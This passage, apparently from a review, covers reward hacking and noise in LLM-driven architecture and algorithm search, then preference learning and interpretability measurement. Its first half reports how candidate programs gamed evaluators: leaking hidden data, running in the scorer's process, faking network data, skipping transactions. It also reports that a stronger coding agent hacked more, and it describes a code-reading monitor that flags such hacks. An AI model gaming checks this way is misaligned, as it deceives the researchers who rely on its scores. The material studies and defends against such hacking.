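Researchers often extrapolate from small networks to large ones. Xu and colleagues searched for language-model designs with a system called ASI-ARCH, which ran 1,773 experiments on networks of 20 million parameters and retested about 150 designs at 340 million. They list 105 that did well at the larger size. Of these, the design with the best average test score at the small size beat a strong baseline, Gated DeltaNet, by 4.1 points at that size but by only 1.3 at the larger one. The design that did best at the larger size had beaten the baseline by only 0.4 points at the small size. Noise also contributed,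 because the small networks answered at most 500 questions per test, which leaves a standard error of roughly 0.8 points on an average of seven tests.

Xu and colleagues then trained five finalists at 1.3 billion parameters. On average, they beat DeltaNet, the main baseline, by 0.77 points on tests the search had used and by 0.29 on six new ones. The optimiser's curse could explain this drop, but the new tests may also be harder to improve on, since Mamba2, a human design the search did not select, shows a similar drop, from 0.71 points above DeltaNet to 0.13 below.

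### Errors that a candidate causes

Reward hacking differs from noise because something in the candidate produces the error. Measuring the candidate again gives the same wrong score, and any copy of the candidate has the same error.

Kramár and colleagues ran into both problems when they used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model rewrites programs, an evaluator scores them, and the best become examples for the next round. They started it from a standard probe design, and it tried about 2,500 architectures. The reward was based on the largest of several weighted error rates, which counted a false alarm on an ordinary request 50 times as much as a missed attack. They later settled on different weights. The search closed about half of the gap in test error between the starting design and a perfect probe.

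In the team's final evaluation, the starting probe design had a weighted error of 3.53% and AlphaEvolve's best design had 2.53%. Most of the gain came from very long prompts, where the starting design missed 88% of attacks and the new one missed 5%. The team's hand-designed probes did about as well, at 2.50% and 2.64%.

The main problem in this search was noise. Test error improved less than validation error, and Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early improvement came partly from lucky random starts. They changed the evaluator to train each candidate from several random starts.

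Reward hacking appeared when the team used AlphaEvolve for a different task, improving the prompts they use to test their own defences. The evaluator counted a missing response as a success, and some early searches found candidates that broke the evaluation. Training from more random starts would not have helped. The team mitigated the problem by counting missing responses as failures. They found such surprises common, and recommend starting with a short search, tracking measures that the search does not optimise, and working out why those lag behind the reward before running a longer search.

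### Flawed evaluators in earlier work

A flaw in a shared benchmark can affect every method tested on it. Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDiscover*, built a system in which a coding agent decides how to search as well as what to propose. When they adapted benchmarks from earlier work to test it, they repeatedly found three kinds of flaw in the evaluators.

| Flaw | Task | Best honest score | Score using the flaw | Correction |
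|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator does not check that the output is a valid solution | Reordering a table | 0.737 | 0.994 | Check the output against the task's own data |
| Candidate code runs in the same process as the scorer | Cleaning a noisy signal | 0.795 | 200 million | Run the candidate separately and pass on only its solution |
| Hidden test data reaches the candidates | Balancing a future workload | 0.153 | 0.201 | Withhold private data and anything the candidate prints |

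Anyone would notice a score of 200 million, but a rise from 0.153 to 0.201 looks like a good result, and a team might well publish it. The rise happened because some candidates revealed hidden data through the feedback channel and later ones used it.

On the signal task, AgentDiscover scored as high as 0.926 under the original evaluator, and the next best system scored 0.823. The winning output did not have the required length. Under the corrected evaluator the scores were 0.795 and 0.779, so most of AgentDiscover's lead disappeared. Farahbakhsh and colleagues excluded the original scores from their comparisons.

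The CloudCast task asks for a program that plans cheap data transfers between cloud providers. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) found hacked results by reading the programs, some of which tried to use the evaluator itself to test their options instead of planning from the information provided. The score is $1/(1+\text{cost})$, with cost in dollars. Genuine programs levelled off near 0.01, a cost of about $99, while hacked ones typically scored above 0.015, which means a cost below about $66. The researchers discarded everything above 0.015.

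They could set that limit because they had read enough programs to know what scores legitimate ones achieve. The limit won't catch a hack that raises the score only modestly. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) describe one on the same task in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. The evaluator calculated costs from network data that the candidate program supplied. The program's plan delivered all the data, so it passed the delivery check, and rerunning it gave the same score. The hack raised one method's apparent advantage over independent sampling from 5% to 8%, which would not look suspicious. Only comparing the candidate's network data with the real network exposed it.

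ASI-ARCH also discards any architecture whose training loss, the measure of its prediction errors, is more than 10% below the baseline's, because a drop that large probably comes from information leakage. A language model learns to predict each word from the words before it. If a faulty design gives it access to later words, it can copy the answer, and its loss drops sharply. Among the 105 successful designs, the lowest loss in the small networks was about 6% below the baseline, so the rule allowed real improvements of the size the search was finding. However, it could miss small leaks, and it would reject a real improvement of more than 10%.

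A code review before training checks for the same fault. At the second stage, Xu and colleagues also tested for it directly, by changing later words and checking that the network's internal state at earlier words stayed the same. This test is better because it does not depend on how much the leak improves the score. But it came after the small-scale search, so a leaking design that passed the code review and stayed within the 10% limit could already have served as a parent.

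### How one hack spreads

A search that draws every candidate independently finds hacks only as often as chance produces them, but an evolutionary search makes more of whatever scores well. Suppose each new parent in a population of 100 is the best of ten members drawn at random. If one member has a hack that scores higher than any candidate without it, that member becomes the parent 10% of the time, and its children usually inherit the hack. Once ten members have the hack, one of them is the parent 67% of the time, and once thirty have it, 98%. Removing the oldest member each round does not stop the spread, because its descendants still have the hack. Children that lose the hack score lower and rarely reproduce.

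A hack can also spread through language models. Many systems show the model several high-scoring programs as examples, so it can copy a hack from one of them into the descendants of a parent program that doesn't contain it.

Oved and colleagues observed the result in a task where the goal is to find a fast schedule for database transactions. The evaluator didn't check that a schedule included every transaction. *Evolution or Illusion?* compares three search methods, each run 40 times. Only one method's best program scheduled every transaction, and it scored 4,386. Another method's best program scored 21,277 by scheduling only one of every 100 transactions. The third method's best program left out about 45 transactions in one of three workloads and scored 4,973, which is 13% higher than the program that scheduled everything.

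The most extreme hack appeared in two of the 40 runs of its method. A team that ran the method once would have had a 5% chance of getting this hack. With ten of the 40 runs, the chance rises to 44%, and the team would have reported the hacked program if it appeared. More searching makes a flaw in the evaluator easier to find, which is useful if someone reads the winning program but harmful otherwise.

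In their study of tokens, Oved and colleagues measured how far a hack spread within a single run. In the worst case, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same hack, and more than a third of all candidates scored at its level. By the original scores, the method's best result was 5.06 times as good as that of independent sampling. When the researchers reran the programs and counted only complete schedules, the ratio fell to 1.02. They dropped three runs because every top program in them was a hack.

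A hack that appears early probably does the most damage. Sakarvadia and colleagues found that new candidates generally became more alike as a search went on, and that the quality of the first 15 candidates could predict the final result. Good searches narrowed too, which did no harm when they had settled on a good design. Forcing the population to stay varied did not reliably improve results, so diversity alone probably would not protect a search from a hack.

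### A second model that reads the code

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, describe Vesper, a system in which a coding agent writes each candidate and an evaluator scores it. A second agent then reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper never uses a flagged candidate as a parent, to try to keep later candidates from inheriting the exploit.

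Without such a check, a hack could spread fast at Vesper's settings. Vesper keeps five populations of at most five programs each and takes 70% of parents from the top fifth of a population, which is its single best program. After every 50 new programs, it copies the best ones to neighbouring populations, so a hack could reach all five populations after two rounds of copying.

Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square to maximise the sum of their radii. With GPT-5.2-Codex as the agent, the check flagged about 8% of programs, or 17% when agents could look up earlier attempts. With a smaller model from the same company, it flagged none. They conclude that more capable models hack more, though they compared only two models, with two runs per condition.

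The benefit of the check is less clear. Without it, searches with the larger model reported sums of radii above ten billion, although the best valid packings reach about 2.636. But after the researchers discarded every score above 3, the best remaining packing from those searches scored 2.63599, equal to the best result with the check, so the hacks had not prevented the search from finding good valid packings. The check also used part of the budget, and in searches where agents could not look up earlier attempts, the number of programs fell from 452 to 338. With the smaller model, which had no detected hacks, results were slightly worse with the check than without it.

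Ishibashi and colleagues give no error rate for the second agent. It may miss subtle hacks, and it may reject legitimate programs that look odd, which would be a particular problem in a search for unfamiliar designs. In circle packing, a cut-off score of 3 catches the worst mistakes. A team that rewards interpretability has no comparable limit, because nobody knows how high a legitimate score can go.

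### Valid designs that people may not want

Suppose a team averages out the noise, tests the finalists at full size, runs candidates separately from the scorer and checks every output. The remaining designs are valid and their scores are accurate, but the reward may still measure the wrong thing.

The signal-cleaning task shows how this can happen even when a correct answer exists. Its score rewards smoothness, but the true signal has some oscillations. Farahbakhsh and colleagues calculated that the exact true signal scores 0.727 under the corrected evaluator. All five systems they compared scored higher, from 0.729 to 0.795. An output can outscore the true signal by being too smooth, and checking the candidate's code or the length of its output won't catch this. The researchers kept the formula so that their results would remain comparable with earlier ones.

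As part of ASI-ARCH's reward, a language model rates designs for qualities such as elegance, for which there is no true signal to compare the ratings with. The rating runs from 1 to 10, with DeltaNet fixed at 5 and Gated DeltaNet at 10. It rose steadily during the search, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that the later designs were more principled and refined. The rise could also mean that the search was finding designs the judge overrates, since selection favours errors in a judge's ratings just as it favours errors in a formula. Ratings from people who had worked with the designs would help to distinguish these explanations.

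Kramár and colleagues' search for probes produced a choice of this kind. Early on, AlphaEvolve found a simple design close to one the team had invented independently. It takes the highest-scoring token for each of several detectors and combines the results with learned weights, and its weighted error was 2.87%. The final design reached 2.53% with extra gates, a second kind of pooling and two penalties on its weights. Late in the search, the best programs contained comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", probably because one of the prompts included a request for crazy ideas. Both designs are valid, and the engineers who would have to maintain the probe should decide whether reducing the error by 0.34 percentage points is worth making it harder to understand and repair.

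## Comparing candidates two at a time

An engineer who has worked with both of Kramár and colleagues' probe designs can probably say which one they would rather maintain, even if they could not assign a numerical weight to simplicity. Preference learning estimates such weights by having people choose between two candidates at a time and searching for the reward that best explains their choices.

### What a choice conveys and what it leaves out

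People are not good at absolute judgments, such as rating each candidate out of ten, although this looks simpler than comparing two. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, point out that a person's use of a rating scale can drift, and that earlier items can affect how they rate the next one. For example, an engineer who gives the first decent network a 9 has little room left to score a much better one higher.

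Asking people for weights is harder still. Dewancker, McCourt and Ainsworth (2016), in *Interactive Preference Learning of Utility Functions for Multi-Objective Optimization*, give the example of a model that predicts who will repay a loan. Its developers know they have to balance two kinds of wrong prediction, but finding the right balance for the business is more complicated. Dewancker and colleagues also expect absolute scores to be controversial among engineers and product managers, and consider it easier to say which of two sets of measurements is better.

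A choice between two designs carries little information. An engineer who picks A over B may find them almost equally good, consider B useless, or dislike both. Some interfaces have an "equal" button, but in Dewancker and colleagues' version it can mean that both designs are good or that both are poor. The engineer also doesn't give a reason or say what to change, which would take a request for improvement.

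People can convey more by ranking several candidates at once, since putting four networks in order settles six pairs. Ou and colleagues tested six interfaces with 360 people, who judged text summaries and colour corrections of images. They recommend having people rank several options and show how far apart they are, which recovers some of the strength of preference that a plain choice omits. Their interfaces also had an "I'm satisfied" button for signalling that a result was good enough.

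In *Personalized Automated Machine Learning* (2020), Kulbach, Philipp and Thoma take the opposite view for machine-learning models. They think ranking more than two is too difficult when the person's goal is complex. Each view may be right for its own material, since a person can take in four images at a glance but might need a day to understand four networks.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most methods for learning from choices use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, or a close relative. It gives each candidate $i$ a utility $u_i$, a number for how much the person likes it. The probability that the person picks $i$ over $j$ is

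$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}.$$

Two candidates with equal utility each win half the time. A candidate that is one unit ahead wins 73% of the time, and one that is three units ahead wins 95%.

Suppose a person makes several comparisons, and in comparison $k$ they choose $i_k$ and reject $j_k$. If each answer depends only on the utilities, the probability of the whole set of answers is the product

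$$L(u) = \prod_k \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_{i_k}-u_{j_k})}}.$$

This is the likelihood. A program can look for the utilities that maximise it, or use Bayes' rule to combine it with a starting guess about the utilities.

These formulas use only the differences between utilities. If every utility fell by 100, the probabilities would stay the same, so collecting more answers cannot show that all the candidates are bad. A team can partly address this by including a design it already finds acceptable and checking which candidates beat it.

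The model estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose, so it can overestimate a weak preference that everyone shares. If two networks are identical except that one is a millisecond faster, everyone picks the faster one every time. The fitted difference in utility is then enormous, although nobody cares much about a millisecond.

The model also cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Ou and colleagues note that such cycles occur, mainly when people judge a long sequence of options. The model treats them as random error and assumes the person's taste stays the same throughout.

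### Learning a trade-off from two answers

A search needs utilities for designs that nobody has compared yet, so the utility has to be a function of things the program can measure. For the phone classifier, we could use

$$u = 100 \times (\ln \text{accuracy} - a \ln \text{latency}).$$

This utility is 100 times the logarithm of the reward that Tan and colleagues used, plus a constant, with $a = -w$, so it ranks designs in the same order. The unknown $a$ is the weight on latency. One unit of utility corresponds to a relative change of about 1% in accuracy.

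Design A has 94% accuracy at 80 ms and design B has 92% at 40 ms. The difference in their utilities is

$$u_A - u_B = 100\left(\ln\frac{0.94}{0.92} - a\ln 2\right) \approx 2.15 - 69.3a,$$

which is zero at $a \approx 0.031$, the tie found earlier. If $a = 0.01$, A is 1.46 units ahead and the person picks it 81% of the time. If $a = 0.07$, A is 2.70 units behind and the person picks it only 6% of the time. A single answer of "A" therefore favours $a = 0.01$ over $a = 0.07$ by about 13 to 1.

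That answer gives less information about whether $a$ is 0.01 or 0.03. The program could separate those values by asking the person to compare A with D, a much faster design with 91% accuracy at 20 ms. A and D tie at $a \approx 0.023$. Suppose four values of $a$ are equally likely at the start, and the person picks A over B and then D over A.

| $a$ | Probability at the start | Chance of picking A over B | Probability after that answer | Chance of picking D over A | Probability after both answers |
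|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25% | 81% | 51% | 14% | 15% |
| 0.03 | 25% | 52% | 32% | 71% | 49% |
| 0.05 | 25% | 21% | 13% | 98% | 28% |
| 0.07 | 25% | 6% | 4% | 99.8% | 8% |

Each update multiplies the current probability of each exponent by the chance of the person's answer given that exponent, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. The person was willing to give up three points of accuracy for a quarter of the latency, but not two points for half of it. An exponent of 0.03 fits these answers best, and the person didn't have to think about exponents to give them.

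The factor of 100 sets how reliably the person is assumed to notice small differences. With a factor of 10, the same answer of "A" would favour 0.01 over 0.07 by only 1.2 to 1. The program can estimate the factor from how consistent the answers are, but needs more than two answers to do so.

Comparisons save the team from choosing a weight, but someone still has to choose a formula that can represent the team's preferences. For example, the team with a firm deadline of 80 ms ranks the designs A, B, C, where C has 95% accuracy at 88 ms. The formula ranks A above B only if $a$ is below 0.031, and B above C only if $a$ is above 0.041. No value fits both answers, so the program would settle on a compromise and treat some sensible answers as mistakes.

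Dewancker and colleagues allow for thresholds by giving each measurement its own curve between 0 and 1 and multiplying the curves together. A curve that drops sharply at 80 ms gives any slower design a utility close to zero. They tested the method on simulated users, with ten questions per measurement, and scored how well the learned utility ranked 10,000 random outcomes on a scale from −1 to 1. The score was between 0.85 and 0.96 for users who wanted a weighted sum of two measurements. It fell to between 0.65 and 0.69 for a user with one threshold, and to about 0.3 for a user with two thresholds and three measurements. These users answered "equal" whenever both options broke a threshold, so many of their answers probably gave little information about their preferences.

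### Giovanelli and colleagues' experiment

Giovanelli, Tornede and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Hyperparameter Optimization in Multi-Objective Problems via Preference Learning*, used comparisons to choose how to score a whole Pareto front, which is a more obscure choice than a weight. Their search adjusts seven settings of a neural network, including the number of layers, their width and the learning rate. For each combination of settings, they keep snapshots of the network after different amounts of training. Later snapshots are usually more accurate but have used more energy, so each combination produces a front of accuracy against energy.

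Researchers have many formulas, called indicators, for scoring a front. Hypervolume is the area between the front and the worst possible result, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Maximum spread is the distance from one end of the front to the other. A user may know what a good front looks like without knowing which indicator to give the search.

The method first tries a few random combinations of settings and stores the resulting fronts. It then shows the user pairs of fronts and asks which one they prefer in each pair. To learn from these answers, it describes each front $P$ by a list of numbers $f_P$, which contains the accuracy and energy scores of the front's snapshots in order of energy use. If a snapshot does not improve on the one before, the method repeats the earlier one's scores.

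Next, a RankSVM turns the answers into a utility. The ordinary version, a support vector machine, is a classifier that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary and leaves as wide a gap as it can. The ranking version looks for a list of weights $w$ such that, whenever the user prefers $P_1$ to $P_2$,

$$w^\top f_{P_1} > w^\top f_{P_2}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad w^\top (f_{P_1} - f_{P_2}) > 0.$$

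Each answer becomes two training points, the difference $f_{P_1} - f_{P_2}$, labelled 1, and its negative, labelled 0. The classifier's weights $w$ then give the utility of any front $P$ as $u(P) = w^\top f_P$. If the answers contradict each other, the method allows some errors but penalises them.

In the phone example, "A over B" requires $a$ to be below 0.031 and "D over A" requires it to be above 0.023. A RankSVM would choose a value between these limits that leaves as much room as possible on both sides. It produces only a ranking, whereas Bradley–Terry would also give the probability of each answer.

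In the last step, Giovanelli and colleagues gave the learned utility to SMAC, a Bayesian optimisation program, which searched for the settings whose front had the highest utility. They used 28 comparisons, one for each pair among eight fronts, and ran the search on 32 datasets, with 30 evaluations per run and three random starts.

The experiment simulated users with a program that calculated one of four indicators for both fronts and always chose the front with the better value. Besides hypervolume and maximum spread, the indicators were spacing, which measures how unevenly the points on the front are spread, and R2, which measures the distance from the front to an ideal point. Lower values are better for both spacing and R2.

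| What the simulated user wanted | Search on the learned utility | Search on the right indicator | Search on a wrong indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| High hypervolume | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.52 to 0.77 |
| High maximum spread | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.19 to 0.23 |
| Low spacing | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 to 0.04 |
| Low R2 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.22 to 0.47 |

Users who wanted hypervolume got 0.76 when the search used the learned utility, 0.52 when it used maximum spread, and 0.77 when it used hypervolume itself. The learned utility therefore avoided nearly all the loss from wrongly choosing maximum spread. But the loss varies a lot depending on which wrong indicator is chosen. A user who wanted hypervolume and mistakenly chose R2 would also have got 0.77, and would have gained nothing from answering 28 questions.

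More questions did not help, and the hypervolume result was still 0.76 with 140 comparisons. The learned utility reproduced the rankings for spacing and spread less well than those for hypervolume and R2, probably because spacing and spread depend on distances between snapshots, which a weighted sum cannot calculate. Its rankings were still good enough to guide the search.

The experiment shows that 28 consistent answers can replace a formula that someone has already written down. It does not test how well people can compare Pareto fronts, how often they would contradict themselves, or whether they would like the final result. Giovanelli and colleagues also restrict the method to two criteria in practice, because people would struggle to compare fronts with three or more.

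Kulbach and colleagues had proposed a similar method three years earlier. They ran an automated model search once for each of several standard measures, such as precision and recall, and collected all the models it had tried. A user would then choose the better model from pairs of these, and a neural network called RankNet would learn a personal measure from the choices for use in a final search. RankNet scores both models in a pair and puts the difference between the scores through the same S-shaped curve as Bradley–Terry. Kulbach and colleagues tested the method on three preferences they had defined themselves.

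Their default was 1,000 comparisons. At 30 seconds each, these would take a person more than eight hours, while 28 would take 14 minutes. Giovanelli and colleagues also believe that pictures of fronts are easier to compare than the predictions and scores that Kulbach and colleagues would show, which seems plausible.

### Choosing the next pair

Even 28 questions may be more than necessary. If we choose each pair based on earlier answers, a perfectly consistent person can put eight fronts in order with 16 comparisons. The other 12 are useful only for averaging out mistakes.

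In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, González, Dai and colleagues (2017) adapted Bayesian optimisation to learn from pairwise comparisons, which they call duels, instead of measured rewards. They fit a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to the results of the duels. The model assumes that similar designs have similar utilities, so an answer about one pair also changes the predictions for designs similar to those two.

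Most later methods use the Gaussian process to model the utility of each design, but González and colleagues used it to model the advantage of one design over another. They then estimated how often each design would beat a randomly chosen opponent, and took the design with the highest estimate as the best. Because a Gaussian process assumes no particular formula, it can learn preferences that a single weight $a$ cannot express, though it usually needs more answers.

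An acquisition function then scores the possible pairs to choose which one the person compares next. González and colleagues first considered choosing the pair whose result is hardest to predict, but this rule could keep selecting two designs that are about equally good, because the result stays unpredictable however often the person compares them. It is better to choose the pair for which the model's estimate of the probability that one design wins is most uncertain. González and colleagues also proposed a rule that balances exploration against testing likely winners. It draws one plausible preference function at random from the model and includes the design that is best under that function in the next comparison.

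Suppose the person in the phone example has answered only one question, picking A over B. The table compares three possible next questions, using the probabilities for $a$ after that answer. Utilities are relative to A.

| Question | Chance of the first design winning | How much that chance varies with $a$ (standard deviation) | Expected utility of the better design | Expected gain from the answer |
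|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or C? | 30% | 3 points | 0.83 | 0 |
| A or D? | 53% | 35 points | 1.04 | 0.48 |
| C or D? | 63% | 35 points | 1.52 | 0.57 |

The result of "A or C?" is fairly uncertain, but A's chance of winning hardly depends on $a$ because the two designs have similar latencies. The answer would therefore provide almost no information about $a$. Either question about D would provide much more.

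Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, proposed the rule in the fourth column. It picks the pair with the highest value of

$$\text{EUBO}(i, j) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{u_i, u_j\}\big],$$

the expected utility of the better of the two designs. This favours pairs that include a very good option for every plausible taste. Here it selects "C or D?", since C is better if latency hardly counts and D is better otherwise. Lin and colleagues proved that, if the person never makes a mistake, the pair with the highest EUBO is also the most valuable one to ask about.

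The last column of the table gives the value of each question. Without further answers, the program would recommend C, which has an expected utility of 0.83. After "A or C?" it would still recommend C whatever the answer, so that question has no value. After "C or D?" it would recommend whichever design the person picked. On average, this raises the expected utility by 0.57, which is worth about as much as a 0.57% relative increase in accuracy. If the person never made mistakes, the gain would be 0.69.

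This quantity is the knowledge gradient. It was easy to calculate here, with four values of $a$ and four designs, but with a Gaussian process the calculation looked intractable, and Lin and colleagues' rule avoided it. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (Wu and Gardner, 2026) gives an exact formula. It uses the fact that "the person picks $i$" is equivalent to "$u_i - u_j$ plus a normally distributed error is above zero". Statisticians already knew how to calculate the average of a normally distributed quantity under such a condition, so the program can work out what it would recommend after either answer without simulating anything. The Gaussian process that the program starts from is still an approximation.

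Wu and Gardner tested the formula on six mathematical functions with two to seven parameters. When simulated answers about the best designs were wrong 10% of the time, the exact rule beat EUBO and the other methods on all but one function. On another function, with answers that were always right, EUBO came slightly closer to the optimum. The exact rule still allowed for errors, so it avoided comparing very similar designs, although those answers would have been reliable. A rule designed for ordinary Bayesian optimisation, with no adjustment for comparisons, also did well.

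Dewancker and colleagues compared two ways of choosing informative pairs with choosing pairs at random, and random pairs did almost as well overall. For users who wanted a weighted sum of three measurements, random pairs did better. Random pairs may have done well partly because the researchers wanted to learn the utility everywhere, whereas the rules above focus on finding the best design.

### Separating measurements from taste

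In the methods described so far, people compare candidates that already exist. If training a network takes hours, a person who answers a question in 30 seconds may have to wait until the next day for the next one. Kulbach and colleagues avoided this by training all their models in advance, but then people cannot be asked about new candidates that the search finds later.

Lin and colleagues' solution, preference exploration, splits the problem into two functions:

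$$\max_{x} \; g(f(x)).$$

The function $f$ takes a design $x$ and returns its measured outcomes, such as accuracy and latency, while $g$ takes those outcomes and returns the person's utility. The program fits a separate Gaussian process to each. Learning $f$ requires training runs, but learning $g$ requires only a person's preferences between outcomes. The person can compare 93% accuracy at 50 ms with 91.5% at 30 ms even if no such network exists.

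The hypothetical outcomes should be realistic, because most people would prefer 99% at 1 ms to anything else and their answer would not help the search. Before each question, the program therefore draws one plausible version of $f$ from its model and considers only outcomes that are possible under that version. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, asking about every combination of outcomes within the same limits usually worked worse.

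These experiments used engineering problems, such as designing a car for safety, and simulated people who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The program began with 16 or 32 designs, then alternated between 25 comparisons and a batch of new designs, with 75 comparisons in total. Of the methods tested, only a search that knew the true utility found better designs. Making all 75 comparisons right after the initial designs worked about as well as spreading them out, so a team could give its answers in one sitting and leave the search to run.

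Other researchers have since used EUBO to tune simulated controllers, the programs that regulate machines. According to the review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), EUBO satisfied users' preferences sooner than random search or a search for the whole Pareto front. The review also lists several experiments on real hardware in which people gave numerical ratings and the researchers used ordinary Bayesian optimisation, so ratings evidently work well enough for some purposes despite their faults.

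Preference exploration works only if the measured outcomes include everything people care about. Interpretability is harder to put into a question than accuracy or latency. An engineer could choose between two introspectability scores, but their answers would show only how much they value that proxy. To judge which network is easier to understand, the engineer needs to see the networks, so the program has to train them first.

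A team can still avoid asking people about things it can measure. In *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, Astudillo, Li and colleagues (2024) ask a separate question for each criterion. For a powered exoskeleton, the wearer might say which of two ways of walking is more comfortable, while a technician judges how they affect the device. The program learns a utility for each criterion and searches for the Pareto front. In six simulated problems, this worked better than learning from a single overall choice. Astudillo and colleagues say that measured criteria would be easy to include. Engineers could then answer only "which of these is easier to understand?" while the program measured accuracy and latency. Separate questions also reveal some disagreements between raters that one overall answer would hide.

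### Searches with many parameters

Wu and Gardner's tests used at most seven parameters. With more parameters, a person can lose patience before a program that explores everywhere finds anything good. In *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026) concentrate the comparisons around the best design found so far.

The paper's most reliable method, TuRPBO, tries new designs within a limited region around the current best. The region grows when the person prefers new designs several times in a row and shrinks after several failures. Two other methods use the comparisons to estimate which direction improves the design, and one of them, PrefSQP, also estimates how the rate of improvement changes. Both assume parameters that can vary smoothly, such as a learning rate. Switching an edge from a convolution to a skip connection is a discrete change, so TuRPBO is probably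 easier to adapt to architectures.

Menn and colleagues tested the methods on functions with up to 96 parameters and on two simulated walking robots with 33 and 102 parameters. The local methods did best in large spaces where good designs were rare and the utility changed steeply. They also tried fewer bad designs, which matters if each trial takes a lot of time or money. They had less advantage in smoother or smaller spaces, and they could get stuck if they started from a poor design. Getting stuck may be less of a problem in architecture search, where teams often start from a network that already works.

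Even a local search requires many answers. For the robot with 102 parameters, each method ran for 1,020 comparisons, after 510 random trials to find a starting point. A person taking 30 seconds per comparison would need eight and a half hours for the comparisons alone. Menn and colleagues simulated all the answers, and they warn that people may be less consistent or unable to tell similar options apart.

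Local search makes this last problem worse, because it compares designs that are close together. For this reason, one of Menn and colleagues' methods keeps a minimum distance between the two designs. In the NAS-Bench-201 space, the closest designs differ by a single operation. An engineer comparing two such cells may have no basis for a choice until they have tried both networks.

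## Measuring how well people can use a candidate

A team can also measure how well engineers do a task with each network, so the engineers don't have to judge which network is easier to understand. A common task is simulation, in which a person sees a model and an input and predicts the model's output.

### Response time as a reward

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, built a search around this task. Most of their models were decision trees, which are flowcharts of questions about the input with a prediction at the end of each path. They looked for the model $M$ that maximises

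$$p(X \mid M)\,p(M),$$

where $X$ is the data. The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well the model fits the data. The second, the prior, normally expresses how plausible a model is before anyone looks at the data. Lage and colleagues used it to express a preference, so that models people find easier to use have a higher prior.

In practice, their likelihood is an accuracy threshold. They trained 500 trees per dataset and considered only those above it. The threshold was 95% for trees that classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and 80% for trees that predict from census data whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. The team therefore chooses a threshold instead of deciding how much accuracy to trade for interpretability. Extra accuracy above the threshold doesn't affect which tree is preferred, so a census tree with 80% accuracy is chosen over one with 83% if people are slightly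 faster with it.

The prior comes from response times. For an input $x$, the human-interpretability score is

$$\text{HIS}(x, M) = \max\big(0,\; T_{\max} - \bar{T}(x, M)\big).$$

$\bar{T}$ is the average time people take to predict the model's answer, and $T_{\max}$ is a cap that excludes outliers. If the cap is 60 seconds and people take 20 on average, the score is 40. The prior $p(M)$ is proportional to the average score over all inputs. Lage and colleagues estimated this average from a small sample.

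Testing all 500 trees on people would take too long, so a Gaussian process predicts the response time $\mu$ for each untested tree, with an uncertainty $\sigma$. The program next tests the tree with the lowest $\mu - \sigma$. It would test a tree predicted to take 25 ± 10 seconds before one predicted to take 20 ± 2, because the first has a better chance of being very fast.

### Small trees that stand in for a neural network

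Nobody can work through a neural network by hand in a minute, so Lage and colleagues have people simulate a small decision tree that approximates the network around one input. The program generates 10,000 variations on the input, using its 20 nearest neighbours in the data as a guide, and records whether the network gives each variation the same answer as the original. It then fits deeper and deeper trees, up to ten levels, until one matches the network on 90% of the variations set aside for checking.

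If over three quarters of the variations get the same answer, the program fits no tree and gives the input the full score, as though people had answered instantly. Suppose the cap is 60 seconds. Network A needs a tree for 60% of inputs, and people take 15 seconds with each tree. Network B needs one for only 20%, but people take 40 seconds. A scores $0.4 \times 60 + 0.6 \times 45 = 51$ and B scores $0.8 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 20 = 52$, so B scores higher even though people take nearly three times as long with each of its trees. This can be defended, because "small changes make no difference here" is itself a simple explanation. But a search could also raise the score by finding networks that need fewer trees, without making any tree easier to use.

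### Four proxies that disagree

Lage and colleagues compared four common proxies for the interpretability of a decision tree: the number of nodes, the number of features, the average path length, and the average number of different features on a path. They treated one proxy as the truth and found that the model it ranked best sometimes ranked very low on another.

A tree can have a shorter average path than another tree even if it has more nodes. If a tree has nine questions in a chain and the first question settles 90% of inputs, its average path is at most $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 9 = 1.8$ questions. A balanced tree with seven questions on three levels has fewer nodes, but every path takes three questions.

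In another simulation, calculating the right proxy on only a few inputs could pick better models than calculating the wrong proxy on 1,000, although neural networks needed a larger sample than trees did. This supports asking people a few questions instead of optimising a formula that may be wrong. However, the simulation's only noise came from the choice of inputs. People also differ from each other, which turned out to be a serious problem.

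### Ten rounds with researchers

Lage and colleagues first tried Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They timed 33 people on one tree, who averaged 31.6 seconds, and 24 others on a tree with longer paths, who averaged 30.9. The standard error of the difference was about 3.8 seconds, so only a gap of seven or eight seconds would have been distinguishable from chance. The medians were in the opposite order, at 26.9 and 30.3 seconds. A full search with this many people would have cost around $1,000, so the researchers stopped using the site.

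They recruited graduate students and postdocs in machine learning instead, seven for the census data and nine for the mushrooms. The same people took every quiz, so differences in their speed no longer obscured differences between trees. Each quiz had eight questions about one tree, and the average time determined which tree came next.

Over ten rounds, response times fell to about the level of the trees that the proxies ranked best. Practice probably explains little of this, since one person who took the same quiz ten times became only about two seconds faster. The search moved towards trees with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths on the mushroom data, and towards trees with the fewest features on the census data. It was guided only by response times and had no access to these proxies. With so few people, though, none of the differences were statistically significant.

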